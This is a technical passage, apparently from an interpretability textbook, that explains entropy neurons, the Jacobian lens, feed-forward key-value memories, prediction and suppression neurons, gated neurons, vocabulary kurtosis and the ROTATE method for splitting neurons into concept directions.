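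*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that trained models have neurons that work this way. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with large output weights but little effect on the logits, and had named them entropy neurons. (Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are.) Training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably had some function.

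Stolfo and colleagues first looked for directions that the unembedding matrix, W_U, maps close to zero. A singular value decomposition of W_U lists perpendicular directions of the residual stream in order of how strongly W_U scales them. In GPT-2 Small, the scaling drops almost to zero at about the 755th of 768 directions, so the directions from there on hardly affect any logit. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

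They then replaced neurons' activations with averages over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a substantial difference for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect on the model's loss was only a small fraction of the total effect. So a fixed scale seems harmless for most single neurons in the last layer, even though Baroni and colleagues found it a poor approximation for the logit contributions of whole heads.

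Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B as well as in GPT-2. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of LayerNorm.

One of these entropy neurons has a large effect when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, and the model became very confident in the second half. When they limited the neuron to its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, because on ordinary text it makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

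The same study describes a neuron in Pythia-410M whose output weights lower the scores of common tokens and raise those of rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of words, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, and lowering their scores corrects the excess. The neuron's token list accurately describes its direct effect, but one can't tell how the neuron affects the output without knowing what the rest of the model predicts.

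### The Jacobian lens

Ablation measures total effects one component and one input at a time. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates them for any residual-stream vector with a single matrix per layer. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the amount by which each number in the final residual-stream vector changes for a small change in each number of an earlier one. With h_ℓ,t for the vector after layer ℓ at position t, the matrix is

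J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over many texts, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards. It therefore includes effects on later tokens, which reach them through attention. For a vector c at layer ℓ, the scores are

W_U J_ℓ c

in place of W_U c. With J_ℓ set to the identity matrix, this is the ordinary vocabulary projection, which assumes that later layers pass c on unchanged.

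In the case where m subtracts half of a's second entry, a small increase in that entry raises the final vector's second entry by only half as much, so J leaves the first entry unchanged and halves the second. J turns a = (0, 2) into (0, 1), so the contribution to Paris's lead before normalisation is 2 instead of 4. Dividing by 1.581 gives the total effect of 1.265. The estimate is exact here because m depends linearly on a, but in a real model it is an approximation.

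One can also apply the transposed matrix to u_w, which gives token w's lens vector for that layer, v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w. The token's score is then v_w · c. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares lens vectors across language and vision models, merges the linear part of the final normalisation into u_w before computing v_w. It points out that v_w is the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts.

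J stops at the final residual-stream vector, before the model divides by the final scale. The lens therefore includes effects that pass through later heads and feed-forward layers but not the indirect effect through that scale, so an entropy neuron in the last layer still gets scores near zero.

### How lens vectors interact with the weights

If lens vectors capture effects that pass through later components, those components should respond to them more than to other directions. Anthropic tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by feeding single directions into the next feed-forward layer and measuring the size of the output. In roughly the middle half of the model, lens vectors produced outputs up to about 10 times as large as random directions did. The output weights of individual neurons produced outputs about as large as those from random directions.

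The weights of individual neurons showed the same pattern. Anthropic compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of lens vectors and of weight directions from neurons in adjacent layers. The best match was a lens vector for about 15% of neurons in early layers and for 60–65% in the middle layers.

Some of this follows from how the lens works. The derivatives in J pass through those later layers, so v_w already gives more weight to directions that the next layer amplifies. Feeding in a direction by itself also differs from normal operation, where the rest of the residual stream affects how a neuron responds.

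A test on attention heads is less open to this objection, because it measures what happens when the heads are removed. Anthropic picked the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied lens vectors between positions most strongly and faithfully, and set their outputs to zero. The model's top next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But in an experiment where the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed, the share of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Removing random heads did not cause a similar drop. The selected heads affect what the model can say later, and measuring their effect on the next token would largely miss this.

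### What the average leaves out

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, so it only approximates the effect of an ablation, which removes a whole vector. Averaging over contexts adds a second approximation. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the errors from both grow with the distance between the layer and the end of the model, which may be why the lens gives unreadable results in the first third of the layers. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a variant called the R-Lens, which changes how derivatives pass backwards through the model so that fewer errors build up and earlier layers become easier to read.

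The averaging has another consequence. Suppose that a direction raises the score of "Paris" by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half. The average is zero, although the effect is large every time. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the average Jacobian can be quite unlike the Jacobian of any single text. They write the strength of the lens's response to a direction as a product of three quantities:

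- how large the direction's effect is on average
- how steady the effect is from one later token to the next
- how similar the effect is across contexts

The lens therefore favours directions that have the same effect nearly everywhere, such as one that represents the topic of a document. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues confirmed that the top directions of the average Jacobian scored higher than random directions on all three measures.

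The lens uses an average derivative, so it should capture the erasure of L0H2, which happens on nearly every input. It is less suited to self-repair, which varies from token to token, because an average is a poor guide to how much self-repair to expect on one input. For a claim about a particular prompt, one would still compute the derivative on that prompt or run an ablation.

### How well the lens works

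Anthropic compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the colour of a planet from a description, the model has to work out that the planet is Mars. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate word near the top more often than the logit lens did on all six sets. The margin was modest on two sets, including the multi-step questions, and large on the other four. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens vector for the intermediate word also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit lens vector. This removal test is better evidence than a readable list of words because it shows that the model depends on the direction.

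However, more of the measured gain comes from counting effects on future tokens than from correcting for changes between layers, which was the stated motivation. Versions of the lens that count only the effect on the current position beat the logit lens only mildly in these tests. This makes sense if a model retrieves facts before they affect its output. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the next word is "plays", so a projection that measures only the effect on the next word would not be expected to show "basketball", which becomes useful a few tokens later.

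An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts, and the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. Using 150 text samples instead of 30 to compute the average for GPT-2 Small didn't help. Testing on tokens up to five positions further ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have had an advantage, didn't help either.

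The next-token result doesn't contradict Anthropic, whose figures show the Jacobian lens predicting the next token worse than the logit lens through most of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result for later tokens is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's findings. But the GPT-2 test did not look for intermediate words, which the Jacobian lens is supposed to be good at finding, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. A separate replication on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 texts, reproduced several of Anthropic's findings. For now, there is reasonable evidence for using W_U J in place of W_U in large recent models, and little for doing so in GPT-2.

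## Feed-forward layers as sums of token-promoting vectors

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so each neuron's term can be projected into vocabulary space separately. Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, but early interpretability research mostly studied attention heads. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each neuron works like an entry in a lookup table, in that it responds to a pattern in the text and raises the scores of tokens that tend to follow it.

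### Keys and values

A neuron's input weights form a vector k_i, called its key, and its output weights form its value vector v_i. Leaving out bias terms, the layer's output for a normalised residual-stream vector x is

FF(x) = Σ_i z_i v_i, with z_i = f(k_i · x)

The function f is non-linear, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If x points in a similar direction to the key, the activation z_i is large, and the layer adds a large multiple of the value vector to the residual stream. The names "key" and "value" come from neural memory networks, which compare a query with a list of keys and return an average of the values, weighted by a softmax so that the weights add up to one. The activations in a feed-forward layer don't have to add up to one, so many neurons can respond strongly to the same input.

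Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. To study the keys, they picked ten neurons in each layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that at least three of the passages shared. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 on, more patterns had to do with meaning, such as passages about TV shows. The students did not look at passages for random directions, so it is hard to know how many patterns they would have found by chance.

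The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues projected each value vector and compared its top token with the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate rose to only 3.5% in later layers, although this is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The test was strict, because it compared one token with one passage. Among the 100 value vectors with the most concentrated token distributions, 46 had a top token that followed at least one of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most. For one of these neurons, the top token was "part", and that word followed 92% of the 50 passages, as in "owing in large part".

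A single neuron seldom determines what its layer predicts. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's output was not the top token of any of its value vectors. This can happen because a token that ranks tenth for many value vectors can have a higher total score than the tokens that rank first for each one.

### Sub-updates

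In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues call the product z_i v_i a sub-update. If the model made its prediction directly from x, adding one sub-update would change the exponential in the softmax for token w to

exp(u_w · (x + z_i v_i)) = exp(u_w · x) × exp(z_i (u_w · v_i))

The sub-update therefore gives w the score z_i (u_w · v_i), the static score u_w · v_i multiplied by the dynamic coefficient z_i. Whether w becomes more probable also depends on the scores of the other tokens, as with any direct logit attribution.

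The feed-forward output (1, −1) from the Paris and Rome example could come from two neurons:

| | Value vector | Activation | Static score, Paris | Static score, Rome | Score, Paris | Score, Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, −2) | 0.5 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | (1, −1) | | | | 1 | 3 |

Neuron 1 is more active, but it adds the same amount to both tokens, so Rome's advantage comes entirely from neuron 2. If neuron 2's activation were 1.5 instead of 0.5, it would add 3 to Rome and subtract 3 from Paris, but its token list would stay the same.

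With ReLU, an activation can't be negative, so a neuron can only raise the tokens with positive static scores and lower those with negative ones. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, whose output can drop to about −0.17. A negative activation reverses which tokens are raised and lowered, but large activations are always positive. The gated neurons in most recent models can have large activations of either sign, which makes their token lists harder to interpret.

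### The annotation study

The graduate students looked for patterns in top-token lists from the same Wikipedia model, now called WikiLM, and from the 12-layer GPT-2. Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer, 160 in WikiLM and 120 in GPT-2. The students classified each pattern shared by at least four of the top 30 tokens as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. Because WikiLM's vocabulary consists of whole words and includes many names, the students had a third class for names when working on that model and also got a short description of each word. Each vector took them 8.5 minutes on average.

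One GPT-2 list contained "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another was mostly relative pronouns such as "which" and "whose". The students also annotated ten random vectors for each model and ten whole-layer outputs per layer. The table gives the share of top-30 tokens that fitted some pattern.

| | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
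| Whole-layer outputs, without stopword patterns | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Whole-layer outputs, with stopword patterns | 39.4% | 46% |

Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "of", and the stopword patterns here include punctuation. Counting these patterns makes almost no difference for the value vectors, where the GPT-2 figure rises to 37%.

The value vectors clearly did better than the random vectors, but the random vectors' rate was still surprisingly high, at about two fifths of the value vectors' rate in both models. One likely reason is that related tokens have similar unembedding vectors, so a random direction that happens to give one surname a high score tends to give other surnames high scores too. In WikiLM, all the patterns in the random lists were names.

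In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens for value vectors but only 4% for random ones. That leaves about 12% for syntactic patterns in both groups, so the syntactic patterns are no evidence that value vectors encode anything. The semantic patterns are fairly good evidence, although the comparison used only ten random vectors.

Geva and colleagues argue that the study underestimates the number of concepts because many tokens are rare words or word fragments, and some patterns, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", require knowledge that an annotator may not have. They are probably right that the students missed some patterns, but someone willing to accept patterns this specific will also find more of them in random lists. Annotators with more background knowledge would probably find more patterns in both neurons' lists and random ones, and it is not obvious that the gap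 between the two rates would grow. A better test would be whether the pattern in a neuron's list predicts something else about the neuron, such as which texts activate it.

The whole-layer outputs did slightly worse than random vectors when stopword patterns were excluded. Geva and colleagues see this as a reason to split the output into sub-updates, which seems right if the aim is to find specific concepts. But an output that mostly raises the scores of "the", "of" and the comma may make the model more likely to predict those tokens, so excluding stopword patterns makes the output look less meaningful than it is.

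In GPT-2, the token lists for value vectors with and without the final normalisation overlapped by 64.5% on average, or roughly 23 of 30 tokens in common. Overlap here is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists.

### Neurons in newer models

The key-value description is still commonly used, for instance in the 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues. With small changes, the formula holds for newer models, but it has been harder to say what an individual neuron represents.

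Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, re-examined which texts activate a neuron. One annotator read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons. In the same test, 35 of 50 sparse autoencoder features were uninterpretable. The 2020 study had found a pattern for every neuron, but it accepted any pattern that 3 of 25 passages shared.

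Ye and colleagues also had a language model summarise each neuron's texts and predict from the summary when the neuron would be active. Neurons in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.710 on this test, compared with 0.679 in a version of the model with random weights. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.751, compared with 0.656 in the random version. As in the annotation study, much of the apparent interpretability also appears in the untrained baseline.

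These tests did not use vocabulary projection, but a paper from Geva's group did. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from the premise that most neurons mix several concepts, so one top-token list per value vector is not enough. Avrahamy and colleagues measured how far a few tokens stood out from the rest of the vocabulary in the projections of neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept. On this measure, the median such neuron was at the 90th percentile of its layer in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B, so neurons with one clear list seem to be a minority. They also tried to split neurons in Gemma-2 into separate concepts by repeatedly taking the top tokens of the projection and masking them. The resulting descriptions predicted the neurons' activations no better than chance.

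### Promotion and elimination

Feed-forward layers can move a token to the top of a model's prediction by raising its score or by lowering the scores of competing tokens. In 2020, Geva and colleagues noticed that when a layer changed the top token, the new one was rarely the token that the layer itself scored highest. They suggested that the layer might instead be lowering the previous top token's score, which would let another candidate take its place.

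Two years later, Geva and colleagues tested this and came to the opposite conclusion. They ran WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 examples and projected the residual stream before and after each feed-forward layer. They then looked at two kinds of event:

- saturation, where a layer moves the model's eventual prediction into first place and it stays there until the last layer
- elimination, where a layer knocks the leading token out of first place (they took the largest drop in each example)

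For each event, they recorded the scores the token received from the layer's ten largest sub-updates, measured by the length of z_i v_i. If layers worked by elimination, the tokens that lost first place should have received clearly negative scores.

| | Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLM | saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
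| GPT-2 | saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

In GPT-2, the winning tokens received an average of 1.3 from each of these sub-updates, and the losing tokens received close to zero. Geva and colleagues conclude that a token usually loses first place because the layer raises other tokens above it. The result for WikiLM is less clear, since the mean is close to zero for both winning and losing tokens and only the highest scores differ much.

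Raw scores contain an arbitrary offset, so a score near zero does not show that a layer neither promotes nor suppresses a token. If the same sub-updates gave competing tokens an average score of 1, a score of 0.1 would push the token down relative to them. Scores for the tokens that took over first place would have settled this, but the comparison doesn't include them. The ten largest sub-updates also typically make up only around 5% of the summed length of all sub-updates in a layer.

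The last layers were an exception even in this study. In layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and 14 to 16 of WikiLM, some of the largest sub-updates gave the leading token strongly negative scores. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to less than 2% of the value vectors. Some of these vectors raise rare tokens and are in the upper layers, while others raise very common tokens and occur throughout the model. Both kinds were mostly active on inputs of three tokens or fewer, or when the next token was obvious. Geva and colleagues interpret the vectors that raise rare tokens as a way of passing on a finished prediction without changing it. These vectors resemble the neuron in Pythia-410M that Stolfo and colleagues later found to correct the model's overuse of common words.

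### Neurons that suppress tokens

Later studies found that suppression is more common than the 2022 paper suggested, partly because researchers began to look at the bottom of the lists as well as the top. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, they found neurons that are active almost only when the current token is one particular word or a variant of it. The largest model had 5,351 of them. The list for a neuron that responds to "weather" has plausible next words such as "patterns" and "conditions" at the top, and "weather" itself near the bottom. Over 80% of these neurons suppress the token that activates them. They appear to remove the current word from the residual stream while adding candidates for the next one.

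Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to a token's position regardless of the text's content. These neurons don't fit the key-value description, in which each key matches some pattern in the text.

Neurons that suppress possible next tokens are concentrated near the end of the model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity between each neuron's output weights and every unembedding vector. They call a neuron a prediction neuron if a small set of tokens has unusually high similarities and the rest are near zero, and a suppression neuron if a small set has unusually low similarities. One prediction neuron promotes tokens for numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and one suppression neuron suppresses tokens that contain an opening bracket.

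In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the layers, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end of the network. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, so it does not depend on GPT-2's tied embeddings. Gurnee and colleagues revised the 2022 claim, concluding that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress tokens.

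Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress, so they don't simply rule out wrong answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they respond when, for example, a year is plausible but not certain, and keep the prediction neurons from making the model too confident.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports the same order in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The number of prediction neurons peaks about 85% of the way through the model, and suppression neurons are most common in the final layers. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports that both types are also mostly in the final layers of OLMo-7B, a newer gated model. With very strict cut-offs, only 1,729 of the model's 352,256 neurons belonged to either type. Gated neurons can also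 have strong activations of either sign, so Gerstner and Schütze had to guess roughly from the weights which were prediction neurons and which were suppression neurons.

Looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, also test how general this order is. In most of the looped models examined in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), these neurons are mainly in the closing layers, which run only once. One model, Ouro, has them in the repeated block, so the later rounds have to undo some of their effect.

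### Promotion and suppression on specific tasks

Counting neurons by their weights doesn't show how much they affect a prediction, so studies of specific tasks measure the scores of chosen tokens while the model runs. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) gives the clearest example of both promotion and suppression. Yan and Jia asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept the cases where all three answers were correct. They projected the output of each feed-forward layer at the position before each answer. From the middle layers on, the outputs raised the scores of all three answers, including those the model had already given. Around layer 28 of 32, both attention and feed-forward layers lowered the scores of the earlier answers. Yan and Jia conclude that attention finds the earlier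 answers and starts to suppress them, and that feed-forward layers strengthen the suppression.

Suppression can also make an answer worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies why models miscount the letters in words even though their internal vectors contain the right number. The final feed-forward layer took about 8% of the probability away from the correct answer in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7.5% in Llama.

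On other tasks, feed-forward layers mainly promote tokens rather than suppress them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test of the feed-forward layers in the last part of one model, which the researchers expected to suppress the wrong answer. When they replaced the layers' outputs with those from another prompt, the effect on the right answer was larger than the effect on the wrong one in every layer they tested. The suppression they had seen in the residual stream came from many small contributions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that feed-forward layers handle "not Y" mainly by promoting tokens for the negated concept. The top promoted tokens were related to it, while the most strongly demoted tokens were mostly uninterpretable.

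So the 2022 account fits the middle layers reasonably well, where feed-forward layers mostly add candidates, but it fits the last few layers poorly. A list of only the highest-scoring tokens can therefore miss the main effect of a late-layer neuron.

### The toxicity experiment

These lists and scores describe what a neuron adds directly to the logits. To see whether the lists also predict the text a model writes, Geva and colleagues used them to make GPT-2 less toxic. In less than five minutes, they searched the top-30 lists for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten value vectors with coherent, harmless lists. One list had "thank", "thanks" and "apologies" near the top, and another had "peaceful", "calm" and "trustworthy". They set the activations of these ten neurons to 3, a relatively high value, for every input.

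GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to lead to very toxic text, writing 20 tokens each time. A continuation counted as toxic if Google's Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored it above 0.5. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, measured the damage to the model's general ability.

| | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 58.5% | 21.7 |
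| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors with low toxicity ratings | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Blocking a list of banned words | 46.9% | |

The ten neurons cut the toxicity rate by 47%. Self-debiasing, which identifies the words the model would produce if prompted to be toxic and makes them less likely, cut it by 37% but raised perplexity less.

The third row is the most useful comparison. The classifier had rated the top tokens of these ten vectors as harmless, but nobody had picked the vectors for a theme such as safety or politeness. Turning them on in the same way reduced toxicity by only 10%. This suggests that the content of the token lists matters, and makes it unlikely that the main result came just from disturbing the model. The annotation study could not provide this kind of causal evidence.

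But part of the result follows from the arithmetic. Adding three times a value vector to the residual stream raises the direct score of "thank" by three times its static score, whatever the neuron normally does. The experiment shows that the value vector can be used to steer the model, but not that GPT-2 uses these neurons to avoid toxic language. To test that, one would have to switch the neurons off in the otherwise unmodified model and see whether the text became more toxic. Researchers have since asked a related question about models trained to be less toxic, where they can compare the weights before and after training.

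The experiment also doesn't separate direct from indirect effects. The ten neurons are in layers 14 to 23 of a 24-layer model, so most of them could affect later layers, and those indirect effects may account for part of the change in the text. The experiment doesn't fully rule out a loss of quality as an explanation either. The hand-picked vectors raised perplexity by 17%, compared with 10% for the vectors with low toxicity ratings, and a classifier may rate less coherent text as less toxic. Ten vectors with meaningless lists, scaled to cause the same rise in perplexity, would have been a better control.

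## Neurons that carry several concepts

Many neurons are polysemantic, so a single list of top tokens often describes a neuron poorly. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on splitting neurons into smaller units, describes one neuron in a small Gemma 3 model that responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and another that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

If a neuron's value vector is the sum of two concept directions, a + b, each token's score is its score from a plus its score from b. A token that gets 3 from each then outranks one that gets 5 from a and 0 from b, so the top of the token ranking can fill up with tokens that fit neither concept very well.

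This problem is less serious when the neuron is strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a separate network that imitates a feed-forward layer using features that are rarely active. Neurons were about as consistent as transcoder features on the texts that activated each unit most, but noticeably less consistent on texts from the whole range of activations.

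Neurons can still be useful units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for singular or plural verbs, with every other neuron held at its average activation. They needed about as many SAE features to do the same.

### Gated neurons

In most recent models, a neuron has two input vectors, w_gate and w_in, and one output vector, w_out, which is its value vector. Its activation is

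z = f(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

and the layer adds z w_out to the residual stream. The function f is usually Swish or GELU, both of which are close to ReLU. The gate mostly controls whether the neuron is active at all, and w_in · x, which can be positive or negative, usually sets the sign.

The value vector (0, −2) from the Paris and Rome example has static scores of −2 for Paris and 2 for Rome. If w_gate · x is 2, Swish turns it into about 1.76. With w_in · x = 1.5, the activation is 2.64 and the neuron adds 5.28 to Rome's score. With w_in · x = −1.5, the activation is −2.64 and the neuron adds 5.28 to the score of Paris, which is at the bottom of the neuron's list.

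Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged but turns its token list upside down, so it is arbitrary which tokens are at the top. For example, someone who looked only at the top of the list for one neuron in OLMo-7B would miss that it promotes "when" through negative activations. These occur when the residual stream contains time-related tokens but not yet "when" itself.

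Swish can output small negative values, down to about −0.28, which can reverse a neuron's usual effect. Another OLMo-7B neuron usually removes "again" from the residual stream, but when "again" is only weakly present, the gate value is slightly negative and the neuron reinforces the word instead.

Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. When the gate is well above zero, f leaves its input nearly unchanged, so z is roughly the product of the two dot products. Large positive activations then occur when x points along w_gate + w_in, and large negative ones when it points along w_gate − w_in. Arora and colleagues also label neurons by sign. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling a single neuron's negative activation changed the model's top answer from the capital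 to the state in most cases.

Projecting a neuron's input vectors into vocabulary space shows what the neuron detects instead of what it writes. The top tokens of W_U w_gate are those whose unembedding vectors would open the gate if they were present in the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze found that w_gate and w_in are nearly perpendicular in most neurons but sometimes detect the same concept. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron whose input vectors both detect the same concept is less likely to produce false positives.

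### Vocabulary kurtosis

A neuron with one clear concept should give high or low scores to a few tokens and leave the rest near the average. Vocabulary kurtosis measures this. If z_w is the score of token w, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the vocabulary, then

kurtosis = average of ((z_w − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

The fourth power gives a lot of weight to extreme scores. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. The table shows kurtosis values for a made-up vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, where each concept raises the scores of ten tokens by the same amount.

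| Effect of the neuron | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| raises the tokens of one concept | 95 |
| raises the tokens of two concepts | 45 |
| raises the tokens of four concepts | 20 |
| raises half the vocabulary and lowers the other half | −2 |

So mixing concepts lowers the kurtosis. However, ten unrelated tokens would also give a kurtosis of 95, because the formula contains nothing about meaning.

Most random directions have a kurtosis near zero. Diaconis and Freedman proved that if many high-dimensional vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular, their dot products with most fixed directions are close to normally distributed. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) makes this result more precise. Unembedding vectors only roughly meet the theorem's conditions, so the kurtosis of a random direction in a real model may be somewhat above zero.

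### Concept vectors and universal neurons

Avrahamy and colleagues used examples from a study of unlearning (making a model forget something) to test whether high kurtosis marks single-concept neurons. In that study, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) searched Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B for "concept vectors", value vectors with a clear and specific token list. They discarded 30% of the vectors in each layer based on their average score, had GPT-4 rate the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector, and picked the clearest by hand. One vector in Llama has "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand" among its top tokens.

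Hong and colleagues then added random noise to each vector and asked the model ten questions about that vector's concept, along with questions about five other concepts. They kept a vector only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept much more than the answers about the other five. This left 105 of 130 vectors in Llama and 180 of 245 in OLMo.

These vectors rank high in kurtosis, with a median at the 90th percentile in Llama and the 95th in OLMo, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Hong and colleagues selected the vectors for their clear token lists, and a clear list tends to go with high kurtosis. The noise test doesn't depend on kurtosis, but they ran it after that selection. Neurons with high kurtosis also far outnumber the known concept vectors. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, so about 1,100 of them have higher kurtosis than the median concept vector.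 Hong and colleagues say their collection isn't exhaustive, so some of these neurons may be undiscovered concept vectors, but nobody has checked how many.

Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked kurtosis during the training of OLMo-2-7B. It started near zero and rose sharply early in training, most of all in the middle and final layers. They conclude that kurtosis reflects learned structure. That seems right, but W_U also changes during training, so part of the rise may come from the unembedding vectors rather than the neurons.

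Further evidence comes from neurons that reappear when a model is retrained from a different random start. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared activations on 100 million tokens across five versions of GPT-2 and called a neuron universal if its activations closely matched those of a neuron in each of the other versions, relative to a random baseline. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal. Most had clear interpretations, and in the later layers almost all were prediction neurons, suppression neurons or partition neurons, which divide the vocabulary in two. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but their skewness, which averages the third power instead of the fourth, is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

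One partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that don't. The neuron has a single, easily described function, but its kurtosis would be low, as in the last row of the table. Low kurtosis therefore doesn't prove that a neuron mixes several concepts.

### How ROTATE splits a neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that a low-kurtosis neuron may be a mixture of several high-kurtosis directions. Their method, ROTATE, searches for these directions, which they call vocabulary channels, using only the neuron's weights and W_U. For a weight vector w, it looks for a vector v that minimises

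loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of W_U v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest is a regularisation term, which penalises v for pointing away from w, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a random vector h and reflect w in the plane perpendicular to it, which gives v = w − 2 (h · w) / (h · h) h. This is called a Householder reflection. For example, h = (1, −1) turns w = (1, 0) into v = (0, 1).
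2. Adjust h by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. The resulting v is a channel.
3. Mask the tokens whose scores from v are more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis.
4. Start again from the original w with a new random h. The experiments repeated this 50 times per weight vector.

A reflection keeps the length of w and can turn it into any other vector of that length, so a single reflection can reach every direction. As expected, using two made no difference. Masking matters much more, because without it repeated runs kept returning to nearly the same direction.

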